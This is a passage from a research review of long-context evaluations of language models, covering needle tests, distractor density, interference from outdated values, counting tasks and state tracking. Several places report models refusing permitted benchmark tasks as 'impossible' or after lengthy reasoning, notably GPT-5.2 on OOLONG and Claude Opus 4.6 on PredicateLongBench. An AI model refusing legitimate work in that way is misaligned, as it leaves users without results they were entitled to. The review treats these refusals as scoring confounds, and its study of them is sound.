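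The experiment does not establish why longer passages help. They mention the subject more often, which gives the model more chances to find them. Some also repeat the answer, as in a biomedical example where the gene and its position appear in the database rows and again in the closing sentence. Longer passages also make up much more of the input. With 20,000 tokens of distractors, a 30-token sentence is about 0.15% of the input, while 5,000 tokens of reasoning are 20%. In the mathematics test, the distractors were themselves long pieces of reasoning, so a one-line answer may have looked unlike text that usually contains a solution.

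Cutting a document down to the one sentence that answers a question could make that sentence harder for a model to find if the rest of the input stays. Bianchi and colleagues advise designers of AI agents to expand important evidence instead.

### What a pass is worth in late 2026

Simple retrieval has improved quickly. *Needle Threading* (2024) found in its own single-needle test that Gemini 1.5 Pro was right every time up to 20,000 tokens and 96.4% of the time at 128,000, but only 30.9% of the time at 630,000. Frontier models now solve RULER's needle tasks at more than 630,000 tokens.

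Newer models also have less trouble finding facts in the middle of long inputs. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated the experiments behind 50 widely cited findings, using 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They fitted a trend to each effect and counted a finding as expired if the effect's estimated strength in September 2026 was no more than a fifth of the original. Twenty-two findings had expired, including the difficulty of finding facts in the middle of long contexts. Another 17 had weakened, including trouble with questions that require joining two facts.

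A finding judged expired can still hold for individual models, because the verdict rests on a trend across all 20. Liu and colleagues found their U-shaped curve using inputs of equal length, so its disappearance would not show whether newer models do worse as inputs get longer or as distractors accumulate. Parapar re-examined such effects with recent models and found that the order and amount of retrieved text still interact strongly with the choice of model and the quality of the search.

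The same model can also do well on one kind of needle test and poorly on another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly perfect in Banerjee and colleagues' haystack of unrelated facts but did much worse on a version of NoLiMa in which a second sentence in the text supplied the background knowledge. It correctly cited the main needle only 64.6% of the time, compared with 95.1% for GPT-5 and 99.5% for Gemini 3 Flash. It cited the second sentence 21.4% of the time, although a model that learned the background fact in training may not need to cite that sentence. Newer models have since replaced all three and may well do better.

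Passing a needle test is therefore good evidence that a model can retrieve one distinctive fact from any tested depth, and that its failures on harder questions at the same length are not caused by an inability to access the text. It also counts against the idea that a large number of tokens is enough to make every retrieval fail. But it gives little indication of whether the model would recognise the same fact in different words or choose correctly between two similar facts. It also doesn't show whether the model would notice that something is missing, because a needle test always contains the needle. Hong and colleagues cite AbsenceBench, a 2025 test of that ability, in which performance also fell as the input grew.

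## More distinct information at the same length

Most needle tests lengthen the haystack, which adds tokens, distinct facts and possible distractors all at once. Other experiments change the text but keep the number of tokens fixed, so length cannot explain a drop in performance. Identifying which property of the new text caused the drop is harder, because adding distinct information usually changes the text in other ways too.

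### Denser text in 12,000 tokens

Dettori and colleagues tested open-weight models with 9 billion to 685 billion parameters on three retrieval benchmarks similar to needle tests. They kept every input at about 12,000 tokens and controlled the needle's position, but the benchmarks differed in lexical density. Models that were nearly perfect on sparse text scored below 60% on denser text.

The three benchmarks also use different tasks, and some might be harder than others. To control for this, Dettori and colleagues varied the density within each benchmark and kept its other properties the same. Performance generally recovered when they reduced the density, especially in the densest texts, where the losses had occurred.

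This is direct evidence for the weak version of the density thesis, that denser text makes models perform worse at a given length. It also means that a model's effective context length depends on how dense the text is, even for simple retrieval. The losses appeared at 12,000 tokens, just over 1% of a million-token window.

However, a denser text may also contain more distractors, so either the distinct information or the distractors could be causing the failure. The same ambiguity arose when copies of one sentence replaced the customer records. The difference matters in practice for a text like a textbook chapter, which is full of distinct information but may have only one passage that could answer a given question. The chapter should be hard only if distinct information is itself the problem. Measuring distinct information cannot separate the two causes, so the evidence has to come from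 experiments that change how closely the surrounding text resembles the answer.

### More documents in the same space

In *More Documents, Same Length*, Levy, Mazor and colleagues (2025) varied the number of documents while keeping the input length fixed. They used 2,417 questions from MuSiQue, a dataset in which each answer depends on facts from several Wikipedia articles. One of their examples asks for the average summer temperature in the state that hosted the 1904 Summer Olympics. The model has to find in separate documents that St. Louis hosted the games, that St. Louis is in Missouri, and how warm Missouri is in summer.

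Each question comes with 20 paragraphs from different articles. Two to four of them contain the necessary facts, and the rest are distractors on related subjects. The researchers removed distractors at random until 15, 10 or 8 paragraphs remained, and in a final version removed them all. To restore the original token count, they extended each remaining paragraph with the text around it in its Wikipedia article. If 20 paragraphs of 100 tokens became four, each would grow to 500 tokens. The necessary facts stayed in similar positions in every version.

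The team tested a small and a large version of Llama 3.1, Qwen2 and Gemma 2, and scored each answer by how many words it shared with the correct one. Most models scored 5% to 10% higher on average with fewer documents, though the effect was weaker in the small versions. The Qwen2 models scored about the same with any number of documents.

Ordinary Wikipedia prose filled the input in every version, so distinct information per token probably changed little, even though this looks like an effect of density. The number of separate subjects changed much more. The supporting paragraphs also grew longer as the number of distractors fell. Bianchi and colleagues found that models make better use of an answer when more of its surrounding text is present, so the longer supporting paragraphs may explain part of the improvement.

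In a further, more informative test, Levy and colleagues replaced the related distractors with paragraphs chosen at random from Wikipedia. The large models then did better as the number of documents increased. Twenty unrelated paragraphs cover at least as many subjects as 20 related ones, so a variety of subjects is evidently not enough to cause the loss. The gain may come from how the researchers built the inputs. With few documents, much of the text comes from the same articles as the supporting facts and may confuse the model. Adding random paragraphs leaves less room for that related text.

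The models scored close to zero without any documents, so they were not answering from memory. They scored much higher when given only the original supporting paragraphs than with any full-length input. But those paragraphs were also far shorter, so the result does not show whether the distractors or the extra tokens caused the difference.

### Biographies that share an attribute

*A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest attempt to vary distractors without changing the length. Its inputs consist of short biographies of invented people. In the standard version, each biography gives six attributes, such as a birthplace, a university and a hobby, in about 105 tokens, and an input of 128,000 tokens holds about 1,250 people. A typical question asks for one person's hobby.

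The researchers defined distractor density as the probability that another biography includes the attribute the question asks about. If the question is about a hobby and the density is 10%, about one in ten of the other people has a stated hobby. The program that builds the inputs adds biographies until it reaches the target length, so leaving out an attribute makes room for more people. The total number of facts should therefore stay roughly the same, while the share that resembles the answer changes.

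The test used one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, and two tasks. One was to find two people's ages and calculate the difference, and the other was to find an attribute in first-person biographies that give the name only at the start. Performance fell on both tasks as distractor density rose, and it fell more on the age calculation. The needle's position also mattered more in that task, and results were worst when it was in the middle of the input. Performance also fell when Chroma added distractors in its own tests.

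Yang and colleagues also placed the biographies needed to answer a question either among other biographies or in the Paul Graham essays from the usual needle test. The same Qwen model did better with the essays, by 7.9% when the question needed one fact, and by 28.3% and then 88.9% as the number of facts increased.

The comparison can test whether distinct information harms performance, because the biographies contain little of it. The program picks each first, middle and last name from a list of 100, so a full name carries about 20 bits. A birth date between 1950 and 2001 adds about 14 bits, one of 500 universities adds 9, and one of 300 cities adds 8. Even if the other three attributes each had a thousand possible values, the total would be about 80 bits, or less than 1 bit per token. By Shannon's estimate for English, the essays have about 4 bits per token. If bits per token determined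 the difficulty, the essays should have been harder to search than the biographies.

Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to coherence. A biography stands out in an essay about something else, which gives the model a shortcut. This fits the view that models struggle when other text resembles the answer. It also supports the earlier prediction that a customer's balance would be harder to find among 600 similar records than in an essay.

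In the same benchmark, the number of distractors grows with input length, so their effect is easily mistaken for an effect of length. As inputs grew from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens, the number of biographies rose from about 15 to 1,250, and in the standard version every biography includes the attribute in the question. Yang and colleagues call context length "the main bottleneck" because nearly all models did worse over this range.

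### Earlier values of the same key

Other values for the same quantity, such as a patient's earlier blood pressure readings, are easier to confuse with the answer than an unrelated fact, such as another person's hobby. Psychologists call it proactive interference when older information makes newer information harder to recall.

To test for interference, Wang and Sun gave models a stream of updates to 46 keys, such as "visual art" and "landform". Each key received between 3 and 400 values, with updates to different keys mixed at random. The model then had to give the latest value of every key. Accuracy fell by roughly the same amount each time the number of updates doubled, and for many models it approached zero. The wrong answers were mostly earlier values of the same key. Answers that had never appeared in the stream became common only under the heaviest interference.

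The stream in this experiment grew from 138 key–value pairs to 18,400, so the experiment does not isolate interference from length. Wang and Sun therefore ran another version in which the stream always contained all 46 keys, with either 125 or 350 updates each, and varied how many keys the question asked about. Llama 4 Maverick was nearly perfect when it had to report two keys and scored below 5% when it had to report all 46. They present this as proof that interference does harm independently of length. But the text did not change, so neither its density nor its number of distractors can explain the drop. The question required more answers, which is a form of inferential load.

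Another comparison in the same study is more useful for judging density. In a third version, the stream contained only the keys in the question. With 350 updates per key, a question about two keys came with 700 pairs, whereas the stream with all 46 keys had 16,100. Accuracy differed only slightly between the two versions, even though the additional 15,400 pairs made the input far longer and added much distinct information in the same format as the answer. Earlier values of the requested keys seem to have caused most of the errors.

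Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *When Context Changes*. They gave one variable a series of values and used unrelated lines to keep prompts the same length. Qwen2.5-7B was almost perfect when the variable never changed, but its accuracy fell as the number of old values increased. Of its 333 wrong answers, 331 were old values of the right variable. The effect was larger in longer prompts, even though length caused few errors by itself.

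Guo and colleagues then took 120 of the prompts on which the model had failed and made matching prompts on which it succeeded. They kept every value in its original position and changed only the variable names in the earlier lines, so that those values no longer belonged to the variable in the question. The number of facts stayed the same, and the new names, if anything, made the text more varied. They built the pairs to study the model's internal workings, so the pairs do not show how often renaming helps. But they do show that a model can fail on one list of facts and succeed on an almost identical one because fewer of the facts give values for the variable in the question.

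A larger study found a similar pattern in models' wrong answers. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (Chattaraj and Raj, 2026) classified 9,753 errors that models made when asked for the latest value of a key. The model gave an earlier value of that key in 56.1% of these errors and a value from another key in only 0.7%, even though the input contained 45 other keys with just as many values. In most of the remaining errors, the model gave no value.

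Chattaraj and Raj also asked the models for the first value of each key. When each key had 300 values, the 39 models were right about the first one 25% of the time and about the latest only 3% of the time. (People usually show the opposite pattern, with new information displacing old.) Both questions used the same streams, so length and density cannot explain the gap. How hard a value is to retrieve also depends on its position among the key's other values.

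These results agree with Liu's finding that rivals do more damage than statements that merely share the answer's format. The biographies seem to be an exception, because adding more ages lowered accuracy even though another person's age is not a rival to the right answer. This may be because the names were similar. With 100 first names and 1,250 people, about a dozen people share each first name, and others share a middle or last name. A model that matches only part of the name will find several candidates, whereas "visual art" and "landform" are hard to confuse.

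### What else changes with density

Tests of density can also change the format of the facts. Yang and colleagues found that some models, including Qwen2.5-7B and an 8-billion-parameter InternLM model, retrieved birth dates better than places or hobbies. The Qwen version trained for million-token inputs retrieved them all about equally well. If a tester makes a text denser by replacing prose with numbers, the new format could hide part of the effect of density in one model but not in another.

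Longer facts raise a similar problem. Wang and Sun lengthened each value by joining words together, as in "AppleOrangeBanana", and gave every key 20 updates. With ten words per value instead of one, every model's accuracy fell below 40%, and with forty words most models scored close to zero. They interpret this as another kind of interference, similar to how people find long words harder to remember. But longer values also lengthen the input and require the model to reproduce a longer string without a mistake, and the joined words may split into tokens in unusual ways. The experiment cannot show which of these changes mattered.

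The order of facts affects accuracy even when the facts stay the same. In most of Wang and Sun's tests, updates to different keys alternated at random, and accuracy declined gradually as updates accumulated. When the same updates were grouped by key, accuracy stayed almost perfect up to a certain number of updates and then dropped close to zero. Frequent changes of subject may therefore make a dense text harder to use, at least until the model reaches its limit.

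Wang and Sun also reduced interference without removing anything. Shortly before the last 120 updates, they inserted a fake exchange in which a user asked for the current values and an assistant answered. Although this made the input longer and added values, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well with 150 updates per key as it normally did with 30 to 45. The exchange may have helped by marking the earlier updates as part of a finished task. A plain instruction to forget the earlier values helped much less, with a gain of less than 10 percentage points at 100 updates.

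Together, the experiments point much more strongly to the number of facts that look like the answer than to the total number of distinct facts as a cause of failure. Random Wikipedia paragraphs, Graham's essays and thousands of updates to other keys all contain plenty of distinct information, and models performed comparatively well with them. Dettori and colleagues' results fit either explanation. Large amounts of unrelated information might still hurt performance in longer inputs or on harder tasks, but these tests provide little evidence of it.

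### Stronger and newer models

Early results suggested that stronger models tolerate dense inputs better. *LongIns* gave models exams with the answers filled in, about a tenth of them wrong, and had them list the question numbers of the wrong answers. As the number of questions per 100 tokens rose, most models did worse, but GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o maintained their scores.

This evidence is limited because the researchers did not set the density themselves. It varied with the type of question, from 1.10 questions per 100 tokens in translation to 2.69 in common-sense reasoning. Models did poorly on the common-sense questions, which the researchers attribute to the varied format of those questions. But models did well on identifying names in a text, the second densest type at 2.32. The type of question may therefore explain part of the apparent effect of density. The strongest models tolerated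 density but still scored lower on longer exams. GPT-4o's score fell from 71 to 32 as the exam grew from 256 to 16,384 tokens and the number of questions grew with it.

Later models vary widely in how well they resist interference. Chattaraj and Raj combined each model's accuracy at 3 to 300 values per key into one score, with a maximum of about 188.

| Model | Score for the first value | Score for the latest value |
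|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 178.4 | 170.3 |
| GPT-5 | 186.4 | about 98 |
| o1 | 186.4 | 22.0 |

A model's size and general ability are poor guides to how well it will handle repeated updates. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers, tied for the best score on first values but came 35th out of 39 on latest values. Wang and Sun found that reasoning versions of models did no better than the ordinary versions in three of four comparisons. Larger models resisted interference better in their sample, but Chattaraj and Raj found almost no relation between size and resistance in a more varied set of models.

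The average scores also hide large differences between runs. With 200 or more values per key, Chattaraj and Raj found that accuracy on the latest values tended to be either above 85% or below 5%, depending on which words were in the stream, even though the length and the number of rivals were the same each time. A single test at that level could therefore be very misleading.

Some newer models have overcome the problem on the simplest version of the task. When Guo and colleagues gave a variable 256 old values and let the models reason briefly, GPT-4o returned an old value on 32 of 36 prompts. GPT-5 and a Gemini model answered all 36 correctly.

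Guo and colleagues also gave a harder test to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, the most recent models in any of these experiments. They wrote logs of 2,048 operations that moved items such as parcels between 16 slots, then asked what a particular slot held at the end. GPT-5.6 Sol was right on 9 of 40 logs and Claude Opus 4.8 on 18, though nine of Claude's failures occurred because it reached its output limit. Both models answered all 40 questions correctly when given the final state instead of the history. A slot's old contents compete with its current contents, but following a parcel through a chain of moves also takes many dependent steps, so competition between values may be only part of the difficulty.

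A smaller test came closer to holding the text constant. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the correct answer for 12 of 17 logs in which some operations took effect only if a later line confirmed them. It gave the correct answer for 16 when the same operations appeared on the same lines but their effects were stated immediately. A difference of four answers is too small to be conclusive. Li and colleagues similarly found that OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 struggled with information-dense puzzles even when the inputs were fairly short, but those puzzles also required the models to connect many facts.

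## Questions that need many facts or many steps

The logs of Guo and colleagues and the puzzles of Li and colleagues were hard partly because they required a model to combine many facts or take many steps. The number of facts or steps often grows with the length of the input. For example, a model counting the items in a list has more to count when the list is longer, though adding text to a needle-in-a-haystack test still leaves only one needle to find.

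### How the work grows with the input

Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5 on a needle test, on OOLONG and on OOLONG-Pairs, with inputs from about 8,000 tokens up to its limit of 272,000. As the input gets longer, the work required stays constant in the needle test, grows in proportion to the length in OOLONG, and grows with the square of the length in OOLONG-Pairs. GPT-5 continued to do well on longer needle tests, but its scores fell on OOLONG and fell at still shorter lengths on OOLONG-Pairs. It scored 44.0 out of 100 on OOLONG at 131,000 tokens and 0.1 on OOLONG-Pairs at 32,000.

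Both tasks use the same kind of data, a long list of short questions such as "What is the highest waterfall in the United States?", each with a user number and a date. The model has to sort the questions into six types, such as questions about a person or about a place. A typical OOLONG task is to find the most common type. A typical OOLONG-Pairs task is to list every pair of users who have each asked at least one question about a number or a place. An answer scores well if it contains most of the correct pairs and few wrong ones.

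If 100 users qualify, such a list has 4,950 pairs. At about eight tokens per pair, it would take roughly 40,000 tokens to write, more than the entire input. Zhang and colleagues asked for a list instead of a count because a model can often count pairs without considering each one. But with this format, most of the quadratic work is in writing the answer. All 20 tasks depend on properties of individual users, so a careful reader could go through the data once, note which users meet each condition, and then pair them up mechanically.

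When GPT-5 could also run code, with the whole input still in its window, its score on the pairs task rose from 0.1 to 24.7, while its score on OOLONG fell from 44.0 to 38.0. A second model, Qwen3-Coder, gained almost nothing from the tool. A short program can print thousands of pairs, so producing the answer was probably a large part of the difficulty. The score of 0.1 is therefore weak evidence about how well GPT-5 reads 32,000 tokens. Zhang and colleagues designed the task to test a possible remedy, recursive language models, which write programs that call a model on parts of the input.

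### Counting across a whole text

The original benchmark gives better evidence on linear tasks. Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues (2025) built half of *OOLONG* from ten collections of short, easily classified texts, such as text messages that may be spam and news headlines on different topics. They gave each item a user number and a date, left out its label, and filled about 95% of the target length with items. The questions are about these missing labels. A model may have to say how many items are spam, which user sent the most spam, or whether spam became more common after a certain date. There are 400 test questions at each length.

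Most answers are marked right or wrong, but numerical answers get partial credit of 0.75^|error|, where the error is the difference from the true number. A count that is off by one scores 0.75, and one that is off by ten scores 0.06, whether the true count is 20 or 2,000.

The other half of OOLONG uses transcripts of *Critical Role*, a show in which actors play Dungeons & Dragons. An episode lasts four to five hours, and its transcript averages 55,000 tokens. Fans have recorded the dice rolls and spells in every episode, so there are correct answers to questions such as how many rolls an episode contains. The relevant moments are sparse but can be hard to interpret. In one exchange, the players mention many numbers but make only seven rolls. In another, they undo a roll and repeat it, which should count as one roll.

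| Model | Short items, 8K tokens | Short items, 64K | Short items, 128K | Transcripts, 55K | Transcripts, 118K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9 | 70.6 | 62.4 | 64.7 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 61.2 | 46.4 | 58.7 | 45.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 50.0 | 48.0 | 50.6 | 33.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1 | 36.6 | 25.1 | 60.0 | 49.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.8 | 35.3 | 23.1 | 45.7 | 32.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 13.9 | 13.2 | 11.9 | 47.9 | 27.4 |

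Gemini 3 Pro was the only model to score above 50 on the short items at 128,000 tokens. The type of question made a large difference for GPT-5, which at 32,000 tokens scored 76.1 on the short items and almost nothing on the pairs. All the models in the table now have successors, so the scores do not show what the best current models can do.

GPT-5 scored about the same on the two halves at similar lengths, and Bertsch and colleagues report that many models did. Questions about the short items often require nearly every line, while much of a transcript is irrelevant to the answer. If the share of text that a question needs determined its difficulty, questions about the short items should have been much harder, so the similar scores count against a simple density thesis. Bertsch and colleagues conclude that models might improve on both halves if they handled length better in general.

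However, the two halves differ in more than density. A spam message is easy to recognise, while a disputed dice roll may take a page of earlier conversation to interpret. The transcripts could be easier because they are sparse but harder because they are confusing, and these effects could roughly cancel out. Results also varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. At about 120,000 tokens, Claude Sonnet 4 did better on the dense half, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better on the sparse half.

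### Running out of room to reason

Some of the lowest scores occur because the model never gave an answer. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before answering, and these count toward its output limit. On the short items, DeepSeek-R1 tended to label every item in turn and run out of tokens before it finished. Bertsch and colleagues examined 2,400 of its attempts and found that 56.3% gave no answer. About a quarter of the attempts included debate about whether the task was feasible.

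The same thing happened to other models. The reasoning version of Qwen3-4B scored zero on the short items at every length because it almost always used its entire allowance of up to 256,000 output tokens on reasoning. The ordinary version scored 55.8 at 8,000 tokens. With inputs of 256,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to answer 64% of the questions, even though the input filled only a quarter of its context window. Bertsch and colleagues did not see this problem in the Gemini models on the transcripts.

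Density does seem to matter here, because a model that labels each item in writing needs more output tokens when there are more items, whatever the length of the input. DeepSeek-R1 scored 47.9 on transcripts of 55,000 tokens and 13.2 on 64,000 tokens of short items. The extra 9,000 tokens can't plausibly explain a gap that large. The model failed on the dense text because of how it approached the task, so the result is weak evidence about whether it could read that text.

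Refusals also distort the scores. With inputs of 256,000 tokens, GPT-5 attempted 83% of the questions about short items and answered 44.5% of those correctly. GPT-5.2 attempted only 32%, often responding that the task was impossible, but answered 52.8% of those correctly. Its low overall score is therefore mostly due to refusals. Its higher accuracy on the questions it attempted does not prove that it handles long inputs better, because those questions may have been easier.

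### How small errors add up

If a test requires every label in a list to be right, scores would fall as lists get longer even for a model with no long-context weakness. Suppose a model labels each item correctly 99% of the time, regardless of how many other items surround it. It will label 30 items without a mistake 74% of the time, but 300 items only 4.9% of the time (0.99^300).

A count can be correct even when some labels are wrong, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. If two labels are equally common and the model confuses them equally often in both directions, it will still get the exact count for 300 items about 24% of the time. OOLONG's partial credit further reduces the decline in scores, but the credit depends on the absolute size of the error, which tends to grow with the list.

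| Items, each labelled with 99% accuracy | All labels correct | Count exactly right | Average OOLONG score for the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 74% | 76% | 0.94 |
| 300 | 4.9% | 24% | 0.72 |
| 3,000 | almost never | 7% | 0.40 |

The imaginary model's decline is close in size to that of real models. At 50 tokens per item, an input of 8,000 tokens holds about 160 items and one of 128,000 holds about 2,500. Between those lengths, the imaginary model's average score for a count would fall from about 0.79 to 0.43, while GPT-5's overall score fell from 85.6 to 46.4. The match is partly a coincidence, since many OOLONG questions, such as which label is the most common, can be answered correctly despite a few mistakes. Still, the shape of the curve alone cannot show that long inputs made GPT-5 read less accurately.

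To test whether mislabelling caused the decline, Bertsch and colleagues added the correct label to every item in the input. If it had, scores should have recovered, especially for the longest lists. Scores rose by between 0.79 and 10.9 points in the four models they tested, and the gains were not consistently larger for longer lists. Mislabelling therefore explains little of the decline.

Other mistakes can still accumulate, because even a model with all the correct labels has to find the relevant items and count them. Some of these mistakes do not cancel out. For example, a model that overlooks one item in a hundred and never counts an item twice will miss about 15 when the true count is 1,500, for an average score of about 0.02. To attribute such mistakes to the context, one would need to know whether models overlook a larger share of items in longer lists, which the overall scores do not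 show.

### Harder questions about the same amount of text

The effect of the question is easier to see when the input length stays fixed. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH*, Jain and Velingker (2026) gave models lists of about 26,000 random eight-letter strings, or roughly 128,000 tokens. In the basic task, the model has to find the list's only run of five neighbouring strings in alphabetical order.

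A small change to the question made the task much harder. When models had to find the longest run in alphabetical order, the answer was still a run of five, but they could no longer stop after finding one because they had to check that the list contained nothing longer. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 97% to 23%.

| Task, at about 128K tokens | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
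| Find a run of five | 97% | 62% | 43% |
| Find the longest run | 23% | 12% | 2% |
| Find a run of five, with eight distractors scattered through the list | 1% | 0% | 2% |
| Find a run of five, with the eight distractors grouped near it | 98% | 70% | 64% |

The distractors are runs of five strings in which two neighbours have swapped places. Scattering eight of them among 26,000 strings reduced every model's score almost to zero, but grouping eight near the answer did no harm and seemed to help. Jain and Velingker suggest that a group of nearly sorted runs stands out, so the model can easily find that region and compare the candidates. Scattered distractors lowered scores much less in word lists from real documents, where Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 61% to 49% and GPT-5.4 stayed at 36%.

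Extra checking does not always lower scores much. In an easier task, models looked for five neighbouring words that matched given strings of letters. Jain and Velingker then asked for all such sequences instead of any such sequence, though there was still only one to find. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 93% to 59%, but GPT-5.4's fell only from 95% to 93%.

They also used shorter strings to fit about 60,000 strings, instead of 26,000, into 128,000 tokens. GPT-5.4's accuracy on the basic task fell from 92% to 10%. Token count stayed the same, so it cannot explain the drop. More strings require more comparisons, but they also produce more near misses. Four random strings in a row will be in alphabetical order one time in 24, so the list of 26,000 has about 1,100 such sequences by chance and the list of 60,000 has about 2,500. The experiment does not show whether the extra comparisons or the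 extra near misses caused the drop.

The main cause of failure was running out of output tokens, which also affected several models on OOLONG. The scores in the table come from tests with a limit of 16,000 output tokens. Raising the limit to 128,000 lifted GPT-5.4 from 62% to 92% on the basic task, but its accuracy on the harder versions stayed well below 92% at every limit. A higher limit did not always help Claude Opus 4.6. When Jain and Velingker raised its limit to 64,000 on five questions where it had run out, it ran out again on some and refused to answer others after generating 50,000 to 60,000 tokens.

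### Chains of dependent steps

Counting takes many judgements, but the model can make them in any order, and one mistake changes the total by only one. In a chain, each step needs the result of the one before, so an early mistake usually makes all the later steps wrong.

In NeedleBench's Ancestral Trace Challenge, the text lists family relationships such as "Ana is Ben's mother" and "Ben is Carla's father", and the model has to find someone's most distant ancestor. The largest puzzles have 512 linked facts. A model that follows each link correctly 99% of the time would reach the end of a chain that long 0.6% of the time, and even at 99.9% it would succeed only about 60% of the time. Li and colleagues found that models often stopped before using all the facts, a failure they call "under-thinking". DeepSeek-R1 did roughly the opposite on OOLONG.

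*RELIC* shows that models can fail on these questions even when the input is not long. It tests whether a model can tell if a set of grammar rules could produce a short string. The model has to find the rules that apply and combine them, and each rule may break a phrase into parts that need further rules. On the more complex grammars, even the best models of 2025 did little better than guessing. Length is unlikely to be the cause, but *RELIC* cannot separate the effect of density from that of the number of steps, because a larger grammar increases both.

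Following changes over time is a more familiar kind of chain. *StateBench* (2026), from the non-profit research institute Ai2, gives the example of a mystery novel in which John hands Mary a knife just before a murder. The accompanying paper, *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026), sorts such changes into four levels of difficulty and tests models on sequences of up to 64,000 changes.

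| Kind of change | Example in code | What the final value depends on |
|---|---|---|
| A value set once | let x = 4 | the only assignment |
| A value replaced by a new one | x = 4, later x = 2 | the latest assignment |
| A value changed by an amount | x = x + 3 | every change since the latest assignment |
| Values that trade places | (x, y) = (y, x) | the whole chain of exchanges |

Models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI did well on the two easier levels. On the two harder levels, their accuracy fell sharply as the sequences grew, and it dropped almost to zero on the hardest problems. Longer sequences have more tokens and more steps, so either could explain the decline within a level. Comparing the levels is more informative, because the models could still find the latest assignment in long sequences, so length alone probably did not cause them to fail on the exchanges.

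A model that has to answer immediately can fail to track even two swaps. In *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, Lee (2026) had Qwen3.8-27B track five items as they swapped places. Without writing intermediate steps, the model got 3 of 100 two-swap sequences right. Its usual error was to report the latest swap as if it were the final arrangement. When it could write out its steps, it got 96 of 100 right. The inputs were too short for a long-context problem to have caused the errors.

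When it wrote out its steps, the same model made no mistakes on sequences of 8, 16 or 32 changes. It got every step right in 23 of 25 sequences of 64 changes, 6 of 8 with 128, and 1 of 4 with 256. With so few trials, these results are compatible with a constant error rate of about 0.2% per change, which would give success rates of 87%, 75% and 56%. Accumulated errors could therefore explain the whole decline, although the data cannot rule out an error rate that rises with length. The written steps also become a long context. At around 240 tokens per change, the rate Lee measured on shorter sequences, 256 changes would take about 61,000 tokens of reasoning.

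The best models of late 2026 can follow much longer chains. Lee wrote documents in which five people swap rooms 1,000 times, one swap per line, and asked where everyone ended up. An answer counted only if all five rooms were right. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol solved all five documents, GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Carbon solved four, and Grok 4.7 solved one. The other four models, including the smaller GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna, solved none. Success took many reasoning tokens. Claude Sonnet 5.5, for example, typically used about 3,100 for 100 swaps and 27,700 for 1,000.

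### Judging the items separately

To measure how much of a failure comes from context, a tester could have a model judge each item separately and let a program combine the judgements. The same model would then answer the question with the full list in its window. If it did worse than its separate judgements predict, the cause would have to be something about handling all the items together. To narrow down the cause, the tester could have the model read the full list and write down a judgement for every item, with a program still doing the counting or following the chain. Good results would mean that the model can read the items in a long context and has trouble only with combining them.

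For the first half of this comparison, Bertsch and colleagues note that a model could label OOLONG's short items one at a time and a program could add up the labels. They had two weaker models label every item separately, but only to remove items that both models got wrong.

Lee came closer to the full comparison, using the documents about room swaps. Besides asking for the final arrangement, Lee split each document into 50-line chunks, had the model list the swaps in each chunk, and used a program to apply them in order. Lee tested seven models both ways on documents with 1,000 swaps. With the chunked method, all seven solved all five documents, including four models that had solved none on their own. Those four could evidently understand individual swaps. But the method shortens the input and also means the model no longer has to follow the chain of swaps, so either change could explain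 the improvement.

Lee also tested whether a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, could read changes in a long context while a program combined them. The model processed 299 windows of 262,140 tokens, each with about 43,700 changes, and a small added component identified every change correctly from the model's internal activity. Without help, the same model had been right on only 2 of 299 sequences of two changes. For text this simple, then, the model could register each event across a quarter of a million tokens, even though it usually failed when it had to combine two steps itself. The comparison is not quite even, because Lee trained the added component for this task.

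Even very rare mistakes spoiled the results when the chain was long enough. When Lee repeated the test on new windows, the component misread only the 278th change in one of them, and the arrangement was wrong at every later point. Two models with 4 billion parameters also read the room swaps in chunks of 50 lines, and each solved three of the five documents with 1,000 swaps. One of them, Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, misread only 2 of the 5,000 lines, but those errors were enough to make it fail two documents. Long context cannot have caused these failures, since the model never saw more than 50 lines at once.

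Swaps are easy to read, however, because the lines always have the same format. A simple pattern-matching program also solved every document. Ordinary records are much harder to interpret. Lee adapted another model with 4 billion parameters to read 500 free-form comments from software issue trackers and identify the value that each one recorded. It was right 68.8% of the time, compared with 61.0% for a method that relied on how common each value was. At 68.8% per comment, the chance of reading ten in a row correctly is about 2%.

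## Does length hurt on its own?

The strong version of the density thesis predicts that padding with no new information will not reduce accuracy. Researchers have tested this with repeated facts, blank space and tokens hidden from the model, and accuracy usually fell.

### Padding that repeats the needed facts

Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg (2024) ran an early test in *Same Task, More Tokens*. They wrote 300 true-or-false questions that each require two facts. In one, the text states that Ethan Washington is in John's living room and that this room has a marble floor, and the question asks whether Ethan is in a marble-floored room. They padded the inputs to lengths between 250 and 3,000 tokens and tested five models, including GPT-4. Average accuracy fell from 92% to 68%. Guessing would get half right, so the models lost more than half of their advantage over chance.

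In one version, the padding consisted of copies of the two paragraphs that held the facts, so the longer input had no new information or distractors, and the model had nothing to search for. Accuracy still fell as the input grew, though GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 lost less accuracy than they did with irrelevant padding.

For most of the models, passages from books hurt performance more than paragraphs taken from other questions of the same kind. If resemblance to the needed facts caused the loss, the paragraphs should have hurt more. Information density may be a better explanation. GPT-4 had expanded each fact into a paragraph under instructions to add nothing new, so the paragraphs contained far fewer facts per word than the books.

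On longer inputs, the models were more likely to give no answer or to answer "false", so faulty reasoning doesn't explain all of the lost accuracy.

### Facts first, question last

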